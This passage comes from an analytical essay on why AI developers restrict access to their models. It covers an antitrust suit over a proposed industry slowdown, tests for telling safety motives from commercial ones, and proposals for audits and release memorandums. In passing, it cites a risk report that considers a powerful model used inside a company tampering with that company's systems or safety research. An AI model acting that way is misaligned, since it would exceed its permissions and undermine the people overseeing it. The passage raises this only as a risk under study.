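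An agreement among competitors is much riskier, even if they all sincerely want to prevent a disaster. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

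The subscribers object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's accountability with collective restraint, not to a company slowing down by itself. Their worry is reasonable, because companies that agreed to slow down could spend less on research while charging the same prices. But their alternative may not work. They cite a July statement in which senior employees of several leading companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If those employees were right, a company that slows down alone would mostly just lose its place to competitors.

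The plaintiffs also have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Four executives who publicly praise the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything, so a court would look for signs that each company committed itself expecting the others to do the same.

The law is thus more lenient towards Fable's limits, which burden Anthropic's rivals, than towards a joint slowdown, which would burden the companies that agreed to it. The slowdown would be more convincing evidence of sincerity, but antitrust law focuses on what customers lose when companies stop competing, and the companies' own sacrifice counts for little. The engineers who banned price competition, citing bridge safety, lost their case for a similar reason.

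Amodei had already asked the US government, in his essay, to mediate safety talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, through a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

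Antitrust guidance could reduce the legal risk for companies that share test results or warn each other about a dangerous flaw, neither of which takes anything away from customers. It would give much less protection to an agreement to hold back better models, because private subscribers could still sue. Congress could block those suits by passing an exemption, but the exemption could also protect a cartel that used safety as a pretext.

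The plaintiffs accept that companies can also ask for a law that slows everyone down, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's filters, such a law could bind the leading company as well as its rivals.

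## How can an outsider tell safety from commercial interest?

Anthropic's limits on rival developers could have come from fear, self-interest or both, and outsiders can't be certain which. They often don't need to know the motive to judge the restriction itself, but it matters more when they are deciding how far to trust the company.

### When motive matters

The American judge Thomas Cooley wrote in 1880 that malicious motives "cannot make that a wrong which in its own essence is lawful" (quoted in Verstein, 2018, *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*). Much the same is true of access restrictions. If a greedy company keeps a tool for designing viruses away from terrorists, people are as safe as if the company had acted from conscience. Szilard's motives in 1934 were probably good, but his secret patent contained very little worth guarding. Outsiders can judge a restriction without knowing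 the developer's motive if they can check the danger and see how far the restriction reduces it.

A developer's motive matters when outsiders have to take its word. Suppose a company says its model can shut down power grids but that it can't safely publish the tests. The claim is good evidence only if the company would have said something else had the tests come out differently. A company that gains from sounding alarmed might have made the same claim whatever the tests showed.

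Knowing a developer's motive also helps outsiders predict its next decision. *After Mythos*, by the US policy group ARI, calls Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview responsible but voluntary, and finds little that would compel the next developer to do the same. Voluntary restraint lasts only as long as the company's reasons for it, so a government that relies on it needs to know those reasons.

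### Danger and gain together

Most developers that restrict a dangerous technology also gain from doing so. To separate the motives, it helps to ask whether the developer would have restricted access if there had been no danger, and whether it would have done so if there had been nothing to gain. The four possible combinations of answers have different consequences when circumstances change.

| Would restrict with nothing to gain? | Would restrict with no danger? | What moved the developer | If the danger ends but the gain remains | If the gain ends but the danger remains |
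|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The danger was enough | Lifts the restriction | Keeps it |
| No | Yes | The gain was enough | Keeps it | Lifts it |
| Yes | Yes | Either was enough | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| No | No | It took both | Lifts it | Lifts it |

Verstein applies the same combinations to employers. One manager blocks a promotion because the employee is brusque and because she is a woman, and would have blocked it for either reason alone. Another dismisses an employee because of his absences and his ethnicity together, but would not have dismissed him for either alone.

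Courts increasingly handle such cases with a "but-for" test, according to Verstein's other article, *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (2018). The defendant loses only if it would have acted differently without the bad motive. A developer therefore passes if the danger alone would have led it to restrict access, however much it also gained. That seems a fair way to judge a past decision, but it is a poor way to predict whether the developer will lift the restriction once the danger ends. A developer that would have restricted access for either reason alone passes the test, then keeps the restriction for commercial gain.

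The two questions are about situations that did not occur, so the best evidence is what a developer does when the danger or the commercial gain changes. However, the two often change together. When somebody publishes an equivalent open-weight model, releasing the restricted one becomes less dangerous and withholding it becomes less profitable, so a developer might open access whether its motive was safety or profit.

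Developers that release their models have mixed motives too, so they have no better claim to be disinterested than developers that profit from restricting access. Commey points out that publishing weights can make a competitor's product less valuable or turn the developer's own model into an industry standard, while strangers are the ones harmed by misuse.

### Sincere beliefs that pay

Some critics deny that safety is a real motive. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) reports a technology insider's view that Anthropic's warnings are hype designed to help it corner the market. The business analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (June 2026) that Anthropic's leaders do believe what they say about safety, and that this belief keeps leading them to policies that are good for business.

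Thompson argues that AI developers spend heavily on models that cheaper open ones soon imitate, so they need to deal directly with users instead of supplying an interchangeable part to other software companies. They also need data from real use to improve their models. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all usage data for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks and would not train on it, but Thompson notes that it offered no guarantee, such as storing the data with a third party. He expects Anthropic to cite safety again when it starts training on such data and when it restricts the programming interface that other software companies depend on.

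Thompson calls the fit between Anthropic's mission and its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He compares the company to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, "and often they were". But people can do without an iPhone, and he fears the same certainty in a company whose technology might one day rival the power of states.

The fact that a developer profits from a belief is not evidence that the belief is wrong. For example, someone has to monitor how people use a model to catch jailbreaks, regardless of who benefits from the data. A company might also have chosen its business model partly because it was easier to make safe.

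It is more suspicious when a company repeatedly finds that the safest policy is also the most profitable than when this happens once. Safety and profit overlap, but they are different aims, so the best policy for one should fairly often not be the best for the other. If a company never finds a conflict between them, its managers are probably accepting safety arguments more readily when the conclusion is profitable. Even sincere people can do this, so outsiders have reason to discount the managers' judgement in close cases, though the pattern doesn't show that any particular policy is mistaken.

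Anthropic's restrictions have not always been obviously good for business. Thompson recounts that earlier in the year the company had clashed with a customer, the US Department of War, because it wanted stricter controls on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use Claude for anything legal. Thompson sees the dispute as a sign that Anthropic wants the final say over AI. But if profitable policies are taken as evidence of self-interest and unprofitable ones as evidence of a desire for power, nothing the company does could count in its favour. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* made a similar complaint about critics of Mythos. The reader suspected that if Anthropic had trained the model to be more inhibited, the critics would have called that a sign that the company was preparing to sell it.

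A useful test must therefore be one that a developer could pass or fail. The nine tests below meet this condition, but each can mislead.

### Does the restriction fit the danger?

A developer should name a specific danger that other people can check, so that nobody has to rely on its word. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview. AISI also ran its own tests. The card's length proves little, and an outside test covers only one version of a model. Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, reports a substantial gap in ability between the early Mythos Preview that AISI first tested and a later version. Requiring a developer to name a danger that others can check can also be unfair to an honest one, because the details that would prove the danger are sometimes the ones that would help somebody cause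 it.

The restriction should also depend on who poses the danger, not on who competes with the developer. If the danger comes from hackers, the developer should give access to a careful competitor and refuse it to a careless business partner. AT&T's protective device failed this test when only one of two hotels with the same switchboard had to use it. The test is nearly useless when rivals are the alleged danger, as with Fable 5's limits on AI development.

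If a milder measure would have prevented the same harm, safety doesn't explain the extra restriction. Outsiders can ask whether a filter, a record of users or a shorter delay would have been enough. But the milder measure may not have existed at the time. Anthropic had filters for Fable 5 in June, but that doesn't show that they were ready in April. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 with filters in April is better evidence that filters were feasible then, though OpenAI may have accepted more risk.

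### How does the developer behave?

People who don't know about a restriction can't object to it or find out whether it does any good, so the developer should be open about whom it affects and why. The developer can reasonably keep the workings of a filter secret from attackers. Outsiders can fairly judge its openness by comparing what it published with what it had promised to publish. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company failed to publish a discussion required by its own safety policy, on how a significantly more capable model changes its earlier assessment of risk. If so, Anthropic's very long system card left out something the company had committed to. A dramatic disclosure is also good advertising, so openness can make a developer look better than it is.

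Admission should depend on an applicant's risk and need, because ability to pay shows neither. A criminal gang may have more money than a hospital. But a high price doesn't prove a commercial motive if the model is expensive to run, and rich companies sometimes protect the most people. The developer also may not have chosen whom to exclude. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to fear that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. An organisation turned away then could easily have been mistaken about who had excluded it and why.

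A developer should also accept the same limits on its own use, or explain why the danger doesn't arise there. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that the model was "used heavily" inside the company for coding, generating data and other work, while the public had no access. If the danger is malicious hackers, this isn't hypocritical. But the same report also examines the danger that a model with wide powers inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or safety research, and keeping the public out doesn't reduce that danger. When the alleged danger is faster AI development, as with Fable 5's limits, the developer's own use is part of the danger.

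### Who can reopen the decision?

A developer can keep a restriction long after it has stopped being useful if no date or event triggers a review. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found that AI companies made access decisions in an ad hoc and opaque way. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding whom to trust. Kembery and Reed want developers to state in advance when they would grant or withdraw access for each group of users, and what would lead them to change a decision.

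A developer can make a promise to restore access meaningless by tying it to an event it controls, such as being satisfied with its own safeguards. Restoring access quickly doesn't always show that the restriction was about safety, since the company may have been reacting to a competitor.

Outside reviewers can examine evidence that a company can't publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone isn't enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes independent auditors who would see non-public information, including how a company uses its models internally and makes safety decisions, and then publish their conclusions. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor.

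Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the highest level, which was not yet feasible in January 2026. A company could therefore still pass an audit while deceiving the auditors. An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models. Auditors who assess risk don't usually hear appeals, so a hospital that a developer has turned away needs somebody independent who can reverse the decision.

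### Why withholding is a weak signal

The remaining test is whether the developer gives up anything by restricting access. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, explains that a person cannot credibly reveal private information when others know she has a reason to misrepresent it. A sacrifice that a liar would not make can therefore be more convincing than an announcement.

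Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, applied this idea to AI in a 2023 brief. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. The brief distinguishes four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
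- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when somebody builds a testing facility.
- Instalment costs fall later, as with continuing verification by outsiders.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. Research into more interpretable models is an example.

An action proves less than people tend to assume. According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), it proves only that the actor expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and the benefits include the message it sends. Let C be the sales a developer loses by withholding a model, R the value of the reputation it gains, and V the value it places on the harm it prevents. A developer that cares only about money withholds the model when R > C. A developer that also cares about safety withholds it when R + V > C. Withholding tells them apart only if

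R < C < R + V.

If R is larger than C, both developers withhold the model, and outsiders learn nothing from the decision. This could happen with AI companies, which can gain prestige from withholding a model and may lose little from a short delay. Restriction has also become more common, which makes it harder to tell companies apart by whether they restrict access. An April 2026 TIME article, which CSET lists as *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, described leading companies increasingly limiting access to their best models.

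Other sacrifices would be more informative. A developer could let an outside body choose who gets access, give away its profits from the restricted model, or stop using the model for the kind of research it denies to others. A company that cared only about money would find these expensive and gain little beyond some goodwill. Outsiders can still misjudge how much a developer is giving up because, as CSET warns, commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. A sacrifice also shows at most that the developer is sincere, and a sincere developer can still be wrong about the danger and withhold something harmless.

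### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A "safety-led" developer would restrict a dangerous model even with nothing to gain, and a "gain-led" developer would not. An outsider starts out thinking that a developer is equally likely to be either.

The developer then withholds a model that it describes as dangerous. Suppose safety-led developers do this 90 per cent of the time in such a situation, and gain-led developers 60 per cent of the time because they like the publicity. Bayes' rule gives the new chance that the developer is safety-led:

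(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The estimate has risen only from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose the developer could also give an independent body the power to end the restriction, and that 40 per cent of safety-led developers that withhold a model do so, compared with 10 per cent of gain-led ones.

| What the outsider sees | Chance if safety-led | Chance if gain-led | New estimate that the developer is safety-led |
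|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds the model | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| It then gives an outside body power to end the restriction | 40% | 10% | 86% |
| It instead keeps that power for itself | 60% | 90% | 50% |

Giving up the power is strong evidence because gain-led developers rarely do it. If a developer keeps the power, the outsider's estimate returns to 50 per cent, which cancels out the evidence from withholding. If publicity became so valuable that gain-led developers also withheld dangerous models 90 per cent of the time, withholding would not change the estimate.

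The 86 per cent is the chance that the developer is safety-led, not the chance that its model is dangerous. A high chance makes the developer's claims about its secret tests more credible, but an honest developer can still misread its results.

### Five restrictions compared

The table applies the nine tests to restrictions from earlier sections. "Unknown" means that the public record does not settle the point.

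| Test | Insulin patents | Refused drug samples | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | Fable 5's hidden limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that others can check | Yes; bad batches could kill | Yes, but the FDA had accepted the buyer's precautions | Partly; outside partners studied it | Mostly; AISI tested it, but most flaws stayed secret | No; Anthropic itself was unsure of the danger |
| Tracks danger, not rivalry | Mostly; competitors got licences after a year | No | Probably; OpenAI had no product to protect | Mostly, though some partners were investors | Unknown; rivals were the alleged danger |
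| No milder means | Probably | No; Celgene could have sold under the approved precautions | Unknown | Disputed; OpenAI soon sold a similar model with filters | No; a visible filter replaced the hidden one |
| Real cost to the developer | Yes for the discoverers, who took a dollar each | No; it kept competitors out | Small | Unknown; computing power may have limited sales anyway | Small; it affected very little traffic |
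| Openness | Yes | Partly; business reasons stayed in internal files | Yes | Mostly; the announcement left out running costs | Partly; public in the system card, hidden from affected users |
| Admission by risk and need | Mostly; makers had to pass quality tests | No | Unknown | Mostly | No; careful developers had no exemption |
| Same limits on own use | Unknown | Yes; Celgene had to follow its safety programme | Unknown | No, but outside hackers were the main danger | No |
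| Date or event that reopens it | Yes; patent expiry | None | Planned stages, with no binding date | Better safeguards, as judged by Anthropic | None |
| Outside review and appeal | Partly, through the courts | The FDA could review but not force a sale | Research partners, but no appeal | AISI's tests, but no independent appeal | None known |

The importance of each test varies by case, so it would be a mistake to count how many a developer passes. Celgene, for example, followed its own safety programme, but that could not justify refusing to sell to a buyer whose precautions the FDA had accepted.

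GPT-2 and Mythos Preview show why a developer's motives should be judged separately from the danger it describes. OpenAI's motives for withholding GPT-2 look fairly good, but the danger turned out to be slight. The evidence of danger from Mythos Preview is much stronger, but Anthropic's motives are harder to establish because nobody outside the company knows whether it would still have restricted the model if it had plenty of spare computing power. The restriction may well have been justified whatever those motives were.

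Fable 5's hidden limits do worst of the three AI cases, mostly because Anthropic hid them and exempted its own research. Neither choice follows from a sincere worry about acceleration, but the table can't show that the worry was insincere.

### Commey's release memorandum

Because a developer can profit from a restriction whether or not any defender gains time, Commey considers its own preference a poor guide to what is best for everyone. He proposes that developers set out their reasons in a release memorandum, written so that outsiders can later compare it with what happened. It would contain:

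- the period the decision covers;
- the groups it affects, such as state hackers, amateurs, chosen defenders and excluded defenders;
- each group's chance of having the capability with the restriction and without it;
- the evidence for how much harm or protection each group would produce with it;
- the events that would reopen the decision.

Commey suggests four events that would each require a review before the next generation of models: the publication of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections. For a defender-first window, the developer would also set concrete milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered.

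In April 2026, Anthropic could have written a memorandum for Mythos Preview predicting how many of the reported flaws would have fixes by autumn. The small number of recorded fixes in November would then have forced a review, as would the Chinese open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 that month. Anthropic might still have had good reasons to keep its restrictions, but it would have had to state them.

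Some of an access policy's contents would be sensitive, so Kembery and Reed suggest three versions: a full one inside the company, a summary for the public and a short memo for government. They also warn that procedures which companies adopt but don't really follow could weaken support for legislation without improving decisions.

The first memorandums would contain many guesses. Commey lists several quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defenders. But if a developer writes down its guesses in advance, outsiders can later see which were wrong. If the errors consistently favoured longer restrictions, outsiders would have evidence of bias even without seeing internal emails.
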